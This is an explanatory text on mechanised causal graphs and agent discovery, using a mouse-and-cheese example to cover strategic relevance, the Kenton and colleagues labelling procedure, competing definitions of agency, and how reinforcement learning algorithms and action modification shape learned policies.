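An arrow is drawn from a mechanism to a decision rule only if the mechanism is strategically relevant to that decision, meaning that changing the mechanism can change which decision rule is optimal. Drawing arrows from every mechanism to every decision rule would miss no dependence, but it wouldn't show which mechanisms matter. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) used strategic relevance between pairs of decisions to break large games into smaller ones that could be solved in sequence. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extended the relation to the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes.

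The graphical test uses d-separation. To find out whether the mechanism of a variable V is strategically relevant to a decision D:

1. Take the influence diagram and give V an extra parent, V̂, with no other arrows.
2. Treat D and all of D's parents as known.
3. Check whether an unblocked path still connects V̂ to any of the agent's utility nodes downstream of D. If so, the mechanism of V is relevant.

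Step 2 reflects how the agent optimises. For each possible observation, it compares the expected utilities of its actions, so only mechanisms that can affect those expectations matter. For the mouse that can't see the cheese, the paths X̂ → X → U and Û → U are both open, which gives the two mechanism edges in its graph.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes the test as sound and complete. Soundness means that it never misses a relevant mechanism. Completeness means that whenever the test finds a connection, the mechanism is relevant for at least some choice of probabilities and utilities, though not necessarily the actual ones. Moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6 leaves the mouse's best policy unchanged, even though the arrow Ũ → D̃ is correct. An experimenter who sees no response to one change therefore cannot conclude that the arrow is absent.

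A missing arrow rules out only direct influence. In the job market example, the firm's payoffs have no arrow into the worker's decision rule, because a worker who knows the hiring rule doesn't also need to know the firm's payoffs. The payoffs still influence the worker's rule indirectly, through the hiring rule.

When the mouse can see the cheese, the diagram has arrows from the cheese's side, C, into both U and D, and the probability q belongs to C's mechanism, Ĉ. Every path from Ĉ to U passes through C and is blocked because the mouse observes C, so q is not strategically relevant. Whichever side the cheese is on, heading for it succeeds with probability p and heading away succeeds with probability 1 − p. The best rule is therefore to head for the cheese if p is above one half, whatever the value of q.

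Hammond and colleagues show that a best-responding agent needs a broader test. A mechanism V̂ matters to the agent's decision rule if it passes the test above or if it is connected to any of D's parents when nothing is known. Both tests assume the agent has a utility node downstream of the decision. C is a parent of D and Ĉ is a parent of C, so q passes the broader test.

The reason is that a best response can do anything in situations that never arise. Let p be 0.75 and suppose that the cheese is always on the right, so q = 1. A mouse that heads for the cheese succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and so does a mouse that always goes right, because it never sees cheese on the left. Both rules maximise expected utility, so both are best responses. Once q falls below 1, only heading for the cheese is a best response. At q = 0.1, it still succeeds 75 per cent of the time, while always going right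 succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Under the best-response relation, q therefore changes the set of acceptable rules, but only at 0 and 1. This does not affect the first test, which requires a rule to be good in every situation the agent might observe, including those with probability zero.

The broader test is the better guide to a policy learned by trial and error. Rewards can favour one response over another only in situations that occur during training, so a mouse trained with the cheese always on the right might learn either rule. The narrower test suits an agent that plans from an accurate model of its environment and works out what it would do even in situations it never expects to meet.

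Changes to the object-level graph can add or remove mechanism edges. Mishra and colleagues point out that if the worker has to go to university, and the firm knows it, the edge from the worker's decision rule to the firm's disappears. The worker's rule no longer affects anything the firm sees or cares about.

### From repeated episodes to one graph

A mechanism variable such as "the mouse's policy" is useful only if we know how to measure it and how to change the mechanisms it depends on. Kenton and colleagues make both possible by imagining that the mouse goes through many repeated episodes. A mechanism intervention persists across all the episodes, so the mouse can adapt to it. To measure the resulting policy, one waits until learning has settled and then records what the mouse does over a large number of further episodes (strictly, infinitely many). An object-level intervention affects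 only a single episode after learning has settled. For a reinforcement learning agent with a frozen policy, a mechanism intervention on the environment means retraining the agent in the changed environment.

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues use a bandit learner to show how the repeated episodes collapse into a single graph. The action is A and the reward is R, with subscripts for two successive rounds.

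1. Draw both rounds, A₁ → R₁ and A₂ → R₂, with a mechanism for each variable. The learner's second policy depends on what it did and what it received in the first round, so add the arrows A₁ → Ã₂ and R₁ → Ã₂.
2. Marginalise A₁ and R₁, which means removing them from the graph and averaging over their values. The path R̃₁ → R₁ → Ã₂ becomes a direct arrow, R̃₁ → Ã₂.
3. Merge the two policies into one node, Ã, and the two reward mechanisms into another, R̃. Observing a merged node means observing its second-round value, and intervening on it means setting its value in both rounds.

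The result is A → R, with Ã → A, R̃ → R and the mechanism edge R̃ → Ã.

The mouse that can't see the cheese illustrates the second step. Suppose that its first policy is "right", and that its second is "right" if it found the cheese and "left" if it didn't. When q is 0.9, the first attempt finds the cheese with probability 0.70, so the second policy is "right" with probability 0.70. When q is 0.1, both probabilities are 0.30. After marginalising, the second policy depends directly on q, which the mouse never observed. The influence passed through the result of a single attempt, which marginalising removed from the graph.

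The same behaviour appeared earlier as one policy with memory, which repeated a successful choice and switched after a failure. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ in whether the two attempts form one episode or two, and this affects what counts as adaptation. If the attempts form one episode, moving the cheese for that episode alone is a post-policy intervention. It makes the mouse go left more often on its second attempt but leaves the policy unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to define where an episode begins and ends before testing whether a policy adapts, especially if the agent can learn from what it remembers.

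Merging also leaves out the first policy's influence on the second. The first policy determines which action the learner tries and hence what it finds out. In the merged graph, this influence would be an arrow from Ã to itself, which the formalism doesn't allow. The merged graph is still a fair summary if learning reaches the same policy wherever it starts. It is incomplete for agents like Brown and Young's, whose preferences from a first stage of training outlasted a second.

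### Why policies are not independent mechanisms

Much of causal machine learning assumes that mechanisms are independent. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) divides the assumption into two parts: intervening on one mechanism doesn't change any other, and knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another. The standard example, which Kenton and colleagues repeat, is the effect of altitude on air temperature. Countries differ in how much high land they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them.

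The ice and the cheese fit the assumption. Sanding the floor doesn't move the cheese, and an observer who knows how slippery the floor is learns nothing from that about where the cheese tends to be. The policy violates both parts of the assumption. Permanently moving the cheese changes the policy, and the policy carries information about the cheese. An observer who knows that p is 0.75, and sees that a trained mouse always goes left, can infer that q was below one half during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the assumption fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to a decision rule.

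This affects causal discovery, the task of inferring a causal graph from data. Suppose that one mouse learns with q = 0.9 and always goes right, while another learns with q = 0.1 and always goes left. Neither can see or smell the cheese. An analyst pools equal numbers of records from the two mice without recording which mouse each came from. In the pooled data, the mouse's choice matches the cheese's location 90 per cent of the time, so the analyst could easily draw a mistaken arrow from the location to the choice. The match arises because q influences both where the cheese is and which policy the mouse learns. Moving the cheese by hand in a single episode would expose the mistake, since neither mouse would change its choice.

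Keeping the records separate removes the false match but leaves another problem. Both the cheese's distribution and the mouse's rule differ between the two sets of records. A method that assumes independent mechanisms would attribute this to two unrelated changes, but the experimenter changed only the distribution, and the mouse learned a new rule in response.

Kenton and colleagues expect this problem in sociological data and in data from reinforcement learning agents during training. Once the policy is frozen, it doesn't respond to changes in its environment, so the first half of the assumption holds for changes made after training. The second half can still fail, because the policy still carries information about the environment that shaped it. Kenton and colleagues suggest finding the mechanism edges first, then using methods that assume independence only where no such edges exist. Finding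 the edges requires experiments on the mechanisms themselves, with enough time for the policy to respond.

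## Recognising an agent by whether its policy adapts

The mouse has counted as an agent so far because the modeller drew its choice as a decision node and the cheese as a utility node. Experiments on mechanisms can check those labels. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, the cheese-seeking mouse is an agent because it would start going left if the cheese moved there permanently, but a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right is not.

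Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a firm and a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Behaviour that is optimal for some outcome is therefore not enough to make something an agent. An agent would also behave differently if its behaviour had different consequences.

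A system can meet this definition without consciousness or explicit plans. Some other accounts have stricter criteria. For example, Richard Ngo's 2020 description of goal-directed systems includes self-awareness and planning.

### Rival definitions, and the thermostat

Kenton and colleagues start from the idea behind Dennett's intentional stance, that agents are "moved by reasons", and turn it into a claim about what would happen under changed conditions. A rock blocking a pipe shows why the changed conditions matter. Someone who supposes that the rock wants to block the pipe will correctly predict that it goes on doing so, and the prediction fails only when the pipe gets wider.

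In 2018, Laurent Orseau and two co-authors turned the intentional stance into a calculation. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the method uses a record of a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than "just a device". The calculation covers many possible utility functions, giving simpler ones a higher prior probability, and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. The underlying idea is that behaviour can be compressed if a system pursues an objective, because a short statement of the objective can replace a long list of what the system did.

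Kenton and colleagues see two problems with the compression account. A system that makes one choice between two options already has a very short description, which no objective could shorten. The method also uses only what the system actually did, so it may mistake accidental success for agency, as with the rock. The rock may not be the best example, since "it stays where it is" is also a short description and needs no objective. A long table of responses that were the best ones only by luck would be a harder case. Under the adaptation definition, neither is an agent, because neither would change if its effects did.

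In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system as any part of the world that reliably tends towards one of a few target states. A room with a heater and a thermostat fits this definition, since it tends towards the set temperature from many starting points. But the definition applies to the whole arrangement and doesn't identify which part is the agent. Flint also proposed that one can redirect such a system towards other targets. Kenton and colleagues doubt that redirecting the system would show where the decision is made, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome, just as opening a window changes the room's temperature.

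In their view, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. Suppose somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule, "on when cold", stays the same, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. If its designers had known about the altered heater, however, they would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, a spinal reflex is an agent only when taken together with the evolution that shaped it. For a trained network with fixed weights, the answer likewise depends on whether one includes its training.

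Adaptation can happen on very different timescales. A person who feels cold can put on a coat at once, whereas a species takes many generations to evolve thicker fur. In a later post on agency for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. An experimenter has to wait long enough for the relevant kind of adaptation, or the system will seem not to adapt at all.

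### From experiments to labels

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for discovering agents. It starts with object-level variables and their mechanisms, none labelled as decisions or utilities, and requires a way to measure and set each one.

1. Pick two variables, W and V, and fix all the others by intervention.
2. Set W to two different values in turn. If the distribution of V changes, draw an edge from W to V. Otherwise, try other values of W and other settings of the fixed variables, and leave out the edge only if V never responds.
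3. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables.
4. Check that the result is a mechanised causal graph. Each object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism pointing to it, and no object-level variable may point to a mechanism.
5. Find out which of the mechanism edges are terminal, using two cutting tests.
6. Label the variables. If a mechanism receives a terminal edge, its variable is a decision. If a mechanism sends one, its variable is a utility. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent.

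Fixing all the other variables in step 1 ensures that each edge represents a direct influence, but it makes the procedure laborious. The mouse's model has six variables, which form 30 ordered pairs, and each pair may need testing under many settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist.

The cutting tests in step 5 examine an edge W̃ → Ṽ, which means that V's mechanism responds to W's.

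- **Cut W off from its effects.** Make W's children ignore it, and see whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If it does, then W matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
- **Cut V off from its effects.** Make V's children ignore it, and see whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If it does, then the response has nothing to do with V's consequences, so V is not a decision made for the sake of W.

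An edge is terminal if the response remains after the first cut and disappears after the second. Both cuts must be interventions on mechanisms, so that an agent can adapt to them. A mouse that hasn't learned that its position no longer matters will keep steering towards the cheese.

### Running the procedure on the mouse

In the mouse example (D → X → U), the floor's grip X̃ is the probability p that the mouse ends up where it aimed, and the cheese's usual location Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. The table shows how the mouse's best choice depends on p and q.

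| Setting | p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Floor much more slippery | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Floor slightly more slippery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| Both reversed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

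Moving the cheese without changing the floor changes the mouse's rule from "right" to "left", which gives the edge Ũ → D̃. Lowering p to 0.25 without moving the cheese has the same effect and gives the edge X̃ → D̃. No mechanism edges run the other way, because forcing the mouse to adopt another rule changes neither the floor nor the cheese's usual location.

The last two rows of the table could mislead an experimenter, because the mouse doesn't respond to changes in mechanisms its policy depends on. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.6 reduces the advantage of going right from 0.40 to 0.16, but right is still the better choice, so the mouse keeps going right. Its dependence on the ice shows up only when p crosses one half. Reversing p and q together also leaves the mouse going right, although its policy depends on both, so the procedure varies one mechanism at a time. Even then, an experimenter who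 fixed q at 0.5 would see no response to any change in the ice, which is why step 2 includes trying other settings of the fixed variables.

Setting a parameter to 0.5 is useful in the cutting tests because it makes a variable independent of its cause. For the edge Ũ → D̃, the first test has nothing to cut because U has no children, so the response remains. The second test sets p to 0.5, which makes the mouse equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese then gives it no reason to change its rule, so the response disappears, and the edge is terminal.

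The edge X̃ → D̃ fails the first test. Setting q to 0.5 cuts X off from its effects, because the mouse is then equally likely to find the cheese on either side. Changes to the floor's grip no longer affect the mouse's rule, so the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

When Ũ → D̃ is the only terminal edge, the procedure labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, which matches the original influence diagram. For the mouse with a fixed habit, D̃ has no incoming edges, so the procedure labels all three variables as chance variables and finds no agent.

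The second cut also rules out a less obvious false positive. Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and turns towards it by reflex, without learning anything, and the modeller doesn't know that the mouse can see. When the cheese's usual location moves from right to left, the mouse goes from turning right 90 per cent of the time to turning left 90 per cent of the time, so its rule seems to the modeller to have adapted. But if p is set to 0.5, so that turning towards the cheese achieves nothing, the mouse still turns towards it. The edge therefore isn't terminal, and the procedure doesn't classify the reflex as a decision.

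### When the labels are guaranteed to be correct

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions about the system, the procedure recovers the system's true diagram, including which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to. The list below gives each assumption and what it rules out.

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, the causal paths from its decisions to its utilities join them all into a single group, and no two agents share a utility. This excludes an agent whose actions cannot affect its own utility. It also excludes a person who makes two unrelated decisions for unrelated rewards, because no experiment could distinguish that person from two separate agents.
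2. After any combination of changes to the mechanisms, every agent adopts a rule that is best for it in every situation it might face, given the rules of the others. This excludes agents that fail to notice a change, learn imperfectly or settle for good enough. A mouse that was content with a 30 per cent chance of cheese could go right in every row of the table, and the experimenter would find no edges.
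3. An agent chooses between equally good rules by a fixed order of preference. This excludes a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese's usual side even when the floor makes its choice pointless. Its response would survive the second cut, like the reflex, and the procedure would miss a genuine cheese-seeker.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges. This excludes, for example, a floor that a caretaker resurfaces to help the mouse find the cheese, if the caretaker isn't in the model. The procedure would label the mouse's position as a decision.
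5. Experimenters can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way they like. This excludes experiments with a limited range. If p and q can vary only between 0.6 and 0.9, the cheese-seeking mouse always goes right and looks like a creature of habit.

The proof starts with any decision that has a causal path to one of the agent's utilities. Experimenters can set the mechanisms so that the utility is 1 if the agent picks one option and 0 if it picks another, and then swap the two values. A rational agent switches options, which reveals the edge. If they cut the decision off from its effects, every rule becomes equally good and the fixed order of preference keeps the agent from switching, so the edge passes both tests.

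The procedure can still find decisions under weaker conditions. The model must include a utility, or a variable on a causal path to one, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Experimenters must also be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent's actual policy must be able to adapt. But without the full set of assumptions, the procedure may mislabel some other variables as decisions.

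Another algorithm does the reverse, converting a diagram with labelled decisions and utilities into a mechanised graph. It adds a mechanism edge wherever the graphical test finds strategic relevance. It marks the edge as terminal if a causal path leads from the agent's decision to the utility without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Under the same five assumptions, converting a diagram to a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Converting a mechanised graph to a diagram and back can lose information. For example, it can lose the edge from the mechanism for users' reactions to the mechanism for a recommender's utility, because an influence diagram cannot represent that edge.

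Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and the others "more benign". That seems fair for players in a mathematical game, but for animals and trained systems the second assumption is surely at least as demanding, since it requires the best possible response to every change. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training, which suggests how easily a learned policy can fall short. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar distinction in their post on agency. They write that refined versions of the adaptation criteria are necessary and sufficient for identifying the decisions and utilities of ideal game-theoretic players. More generally, a mechanism that adapts to another *may* belong to a decision. Adaptation in a real system is therefore good evidence of agency, but a failure to adapt might only mean that the system adapts badly.

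### Two failures

Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of system that break the first assumption and that the procedure gets wrong.

The procedure treats two agents with a shared utility, such as the person and the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a single agent. It draws the mechanised graph correctly, but assigns all the decisions to one agent because terminal edges run to them all from the shared utility. This merges two parties with different information and hides the fact that the robot has to work out what the person wants.

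Kenton and colleagues suggest that sufficient recall, the absence of cycles among an agent's own decision rules, might help to distinguish one agent from two. A cycle among decisions that seem to belong to one agent could therefore be a sign that there are two agents. They leave this for future work, and it would not help if one forgetful agent had made all the decisions.

The other failure arises when an agent's policy affects its utility but its action does not. Suppose a factory decides each day whether to follow the safety rules without knowing whether an inspector will come, and the inspector cares only about whether the factory complies. Today's inspection can't change what the factory does today, but a policy of frequent inspections gives the factory a reason to comply. The influence runs from the inspector's policy to the factory's policy, then to the factory's action, and finally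 to the inspector's utility.

The second assumption prevents the inspector from taking advantage of this. A best response takes the factory's policy as given, and every inspection policy is then equally good for the inspector. The inspector's rule never responds to anything, so the procedure labels both the inspector's decision and the inspector's utility as chance variables. Yet a real inspector might well inspect more often if inspections were found to work. Jørgensen and colleagues define a rationality relation that fits this behaviour better, "first mover rationality", in which an agent chooses its rule assuming that the others will adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit this influence and how to extend the labelling procedure to them.

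### Is the division into two layers arbitrary?

The procedure assumes that someone has already divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the definition determines what counts as a mechanism. They consider a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves. A model of this can have just three variables, for the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese, or it can also include a mechanism for each. Both versions describe essentially the same system, but the procedure can find an agent only in the second, because the first has no mechanism edges to test.

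The bandit example in the appendix to *Discovering Agents* gives the best argument that the division between object-level variables and mechanisms need not be a matter of taste. If a situation repeats, a modeller can start with only the object-level variables and work out the mechanisms. Variables that take a new value in each episode are object-level, and those that persist across episodes and shape what the agent learns are mechanisms. When a mouse returns to the same floor every day, the experiment therefore determines the division.

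This reply works less well when nothing repeats, or when it isn't clear where one episode ends and the next begins. People can also revise a policy after a single piece of news. Kenton and colleagues count this ability in favour of their method, since an experimenter can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. But it makes the boundary between the object level and the mechanisms less clear. If the news is an object-level event that changes the person's policy, the graph has an edge from an object-level variable to a mechanism, and step 4 rejects it. If the news is something the person observes before acting, the person has one fixed policy that already includes a response to it, so no adaptation has taken place. The modeller can avoid both problems by treating the news as part of a lasting change to the mechanisms, but the person's behaviour does not determine whether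 to describe them this way.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the division by defining a measure of goal-directedness on ordinary causal models, without mechanisms. They acknowledge that the measure describes behaviour in the conditions where it was observed, and may not carry over to changed conditions. It may therefore miss the difference between the rock and the firm, which appears only when conditions change.

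### How labels depend on the choice of variables

Even when the layers are clearly divided, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a manufacturer builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. Three modellers who include different variables get different labels.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance |
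|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness | thermometer |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness | none |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer | none |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if manufacturers read blueprints differently, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The second modeller leaves the blueprint out of the model and finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer. The third finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

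These results don't contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the models. In the first, it is how a blueprint determines a thermometer, and in the second, it is which thermometers get made. In general, if a model leaves out a utility, the variables that directly influence that utility are labelled as utilities instead. If it leaves out a decision, the variables that the decision directly influences are labelled as decisions.

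All three modellers detect the designer's purpose and disagree only about where in the chain to place it. The choice of model matters more for the thermostat, because including or excluding the designers determines whether there is an agent at all. A model can also miss agency that exists outside it. In MacDermott and colleagues' post, a man waters his lawn with a sprinkler, and the model contains only the sprinkler and the grass. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in that model, though he can still walk around his garden.

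Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a further choice, and that these choices together make up a reference frame.

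- **Boundary.** A person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on the activity. With a neural network that chooses actions, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies.
- **Source of action.** Here Abel and colleagues rely on the result from *Discovering Agents* that the labels depend on the choice of variables.
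- **Goal.** One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal, or a rock as wanting to roll downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour whatsoever. Some extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if one regards it as a single fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

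Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. They don't settle how to choose a frame, though they suggest one could prefer frames that predict or explain more.

Their argument supports the claim that judging whether something is an agent requires a frame, but it gives less support to the idea that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Once the variables, layers and timescale are fixed, people who disagree about whether the mouse's policy responds to a change in the ice can test it by experiment. Many frames will also give the same answer. For example, the rock does not adapt to a wider pipe under any description of the pipe, unless the frame includes someone who chose the rock. A claim such as "this system is an agent" should therefore specify what the system includes and which changes it would adapt to.

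Jørgensen and colleagues' more recent work makes some of this precise by defining an agent relative to a utility function and a rationality relation. Every variable is then trivially an agent, since any behaviour is a best response if utility is constant. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but still admits things one might want to exclude, such as the floor, if it gets icier whenever the building's heating is turned down. Its grip then responds to another mechanism, so with a constant utility it counts as a non-trivial agent. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' second cutting test, because the floor would freeze whether or not that had any consequences.

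Jørgensen and colleagues also study what happens when a modeller replaces a detailed model with a coarser one, for instance by treating a group of agents as one. They prove that if the mechanisms that make up a supposed agent's decision all stay fixed when other mechanisms change, the coarser model cannot turn them into a non-trivial agent. For example, grouping rocks together cannot produce something that adapts. The proof assumes that the coarser model correctly reproduces the effects of interventions in the detailed model, that every intervention in the coarser model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the coarser model keeps all the distinctions among the things the supposed agent observes.

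When the parts do adapt, one can test whether the group behaves like a single agent by checking how well that assumption predicts the group's behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country chose its pollution level by vote. They changed the citizens' preferences, calculated the outcome with every citizen as a separate player, and tried to predict it using a model with only five players, one per country. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay the same.

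The five-player model's error was 88.6 per cent smaller than the baseline's when the median vote decided the level of pollution, and 95.0 per cent smaller under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting scheme. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3 per cent larger than the baseline's. So, in this simulation, whether it was useful to treat a country as an agent depended on how its citizens made decisions. The poor result for random choice might also be due to the form the researchers assumed for each country's utility, or to insufficient training of the neural network that learned how citizens' preferences affected that utility.

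## How training determines what a policy depends on

The thermostat counted as an agent only when taken together with its designers. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent but conclude that the learned policy generally is not one, because it stops adapting once its parameters are frozen.

A policy with frozen parameters might still steer a robot round obstacles to its target from anywhere in a building. But if someone swaps the wires to the robot's left and right wheels, the policy may keep sending the same commands and drive it into a wall. Kenton and colleagues write that detecting goal-directed behaviour often means examining the process that created an agent as well as the agent itself, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

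### Frozen policies that still learn

Some policies could cope with the swapped wires even though their parameters are frozen. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy with memory on many related environments, so that it can infer during an episode which environment it is in. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini et al., 2025) describes agents that solve new tasks by using their history of observations and actions, without parameter updates. Language models do something similar when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

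Suppose a mouse trains on the icy floor in episodes of 50 attempts. The cheese is usually on the right (q = 0.9) in half of the episodes and usually on the left (q = 0.1) in the others. The mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75 and learns only whether it found the cheese. Under the best policy, the mouse keeps a score, adding a point when it goes right and succeeds or goes left and fails, and subtracting a point otherwise. Each added point multiplies the odds that the cheese is usually on the right by 7/3, because a result that adds a point has probability 0.7 if the cheese is usually on the right and 0.3 if it is usually on the left. The mouse goes right when the score is positive and left when it is negative.

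Whether this counts as adaptation depends on where an episode ends, as it did for the mouse that had two attempts. If each attempt is an episode, the policy adapts to where the cheese has usually been. It also passes the cutting test, which the mouse with a reflex failed. When the floor is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side, its results carry no information about where the cheese is, so its choices stop responding to q. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the frozen network is an agent on this shorter timescale, and the training process is an agent on a longer one.

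The frozen network can adapt only in ways that training prepared it for. When the score is 4, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese then moves to the left for good, the score falls by an average of 0.4 per attempt, so the mouse takes an average of ten attempts to become undecided. If the cheese had often moved during training episodes, training would have favoured a policy that gave old results less weight and switched sooner. If the cheese had always been on the right in training, the mouse would have had no use for a memory.

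### One long problem or a mechanism edge

A modeller can draw the learning mouse in two ways. The long problem puts all the attempts in one influence diagram, with q as a hidden parameter. The mechanised graph shows only one attempt and summarises the outcome of learning with a mechanism edge from the cheese's usual location to the policy.

The long problem can represent exploration. Suppose the mouse has two attempts, and on each it can go left, go right or stay in the middle and eat crumbs worth 0.52. Staying in the middle twice is worth 1.04. Trying one side first is worth only 0.50, but the mouse learns something about q from the result, which raises the value of the second attempt to 0.58, for a total of 1.08. Under the best policy, the mouse therefore gives up 0.02 on the first attempt to learn about q. The mechanised graph has no earlier attempt in which to explore, only the policy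 that learning reaches for each value of q.

The policy the mouse ends up with depends on how it learns. A mouse that always takes the option with the highest estimated value for the next attempt would never leave the crumbs, because it estimates that each side is worth 0.50. It would never find out where the cheese is, so its policy would not depend on q, and the mechanism edge would be missing. If the mouse explored more, the edge would be present in the same environment.

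The long problem is limited in a different way, because the modeller has to list the possible environments in advance and give each a prior probability. A mechanism edge also covers changes nobody planned for, as long as someone can make the change, retrain the agent and look at the result.

Giving the agent an observation can move a dependence from the mechanism level to the object level. Suppose a lamp lights up on the side where the cheese usually is, and training includes episodes with the light on each side. The mouse can learn to go towards the light, which finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time whichever side is lit. The cheese's usual side is now an object-level variable with an information edge, through the lamp, into the mouse's decision. If the cheese and the light both switch sides for a single episode, the mouse goes the other way without any change of policy. Without the lamp,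 it would have had to learn a new policy to do so.

The policy now depends on how the lamp works. If someone rewires it to light the wrong side, the mouse succeeds only 30 per cent of the time until it learns to go away from the light. So there is still a mechanism edge, but it starts at the lamp's wiring.

### Two algorithms at the edge of a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* has an example in which two standard algorithms learn different policies in the same environment. An agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto a cliff square gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

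Both algorithms estimate action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on in some specified way. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received and s′ is the new state:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest value of any action in s′)

SARSA: r + γ × (the value of the action the agent takes next in s′)

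SARSA's name comes from the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. In the cliff example, γ is 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε = 0.1 it picks one of the four directions at random to explore.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, 13 moves along the edge of the cliff. Its target uses the value of the best next action, so its estimates ignore the risk of a random step over the edge. SARSA's target uses the actions that the agent actually takes, including the random ones. On each edge square, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of exploring downwards and falling, which reduces the return by 2.5 on average. Over ten squares the expected loss is roughly 25, not counting the time lost by starting again. A route along the top row takes only 4 more moves, so SARSA learns to go through the upper part of the grid.

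While exploration continues, the SARSA agent collects more reward because it falls less often. If exploration stops after training, the Q-learning agent has the better route. If ε falls gradually to zero during training, SARSA also learns the edge path.

In a mechanised graph, the exploration rate has an arrow into the policy that SARSA learns but not into the policy that Q-learning learns, as long as the Q-learning agent explores enough to learn. Strategic relevance shows which mechanisms can change the optimal policy for a given objective, but predicting which mechanisms will change a learned policy also requires knowing the algorithm.

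### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Exploration is one of many reasons an agent may not take the action its policy chose. A supervisor may overrule it, a motor may be faulty, or engineers may introduce errors when they compress the policy to fit on a small chip. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse all such cases together. They add to the Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this probability is π(a | s).

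The function can depend on the whole policy as well as on the chosen action, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network's hidden activity and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

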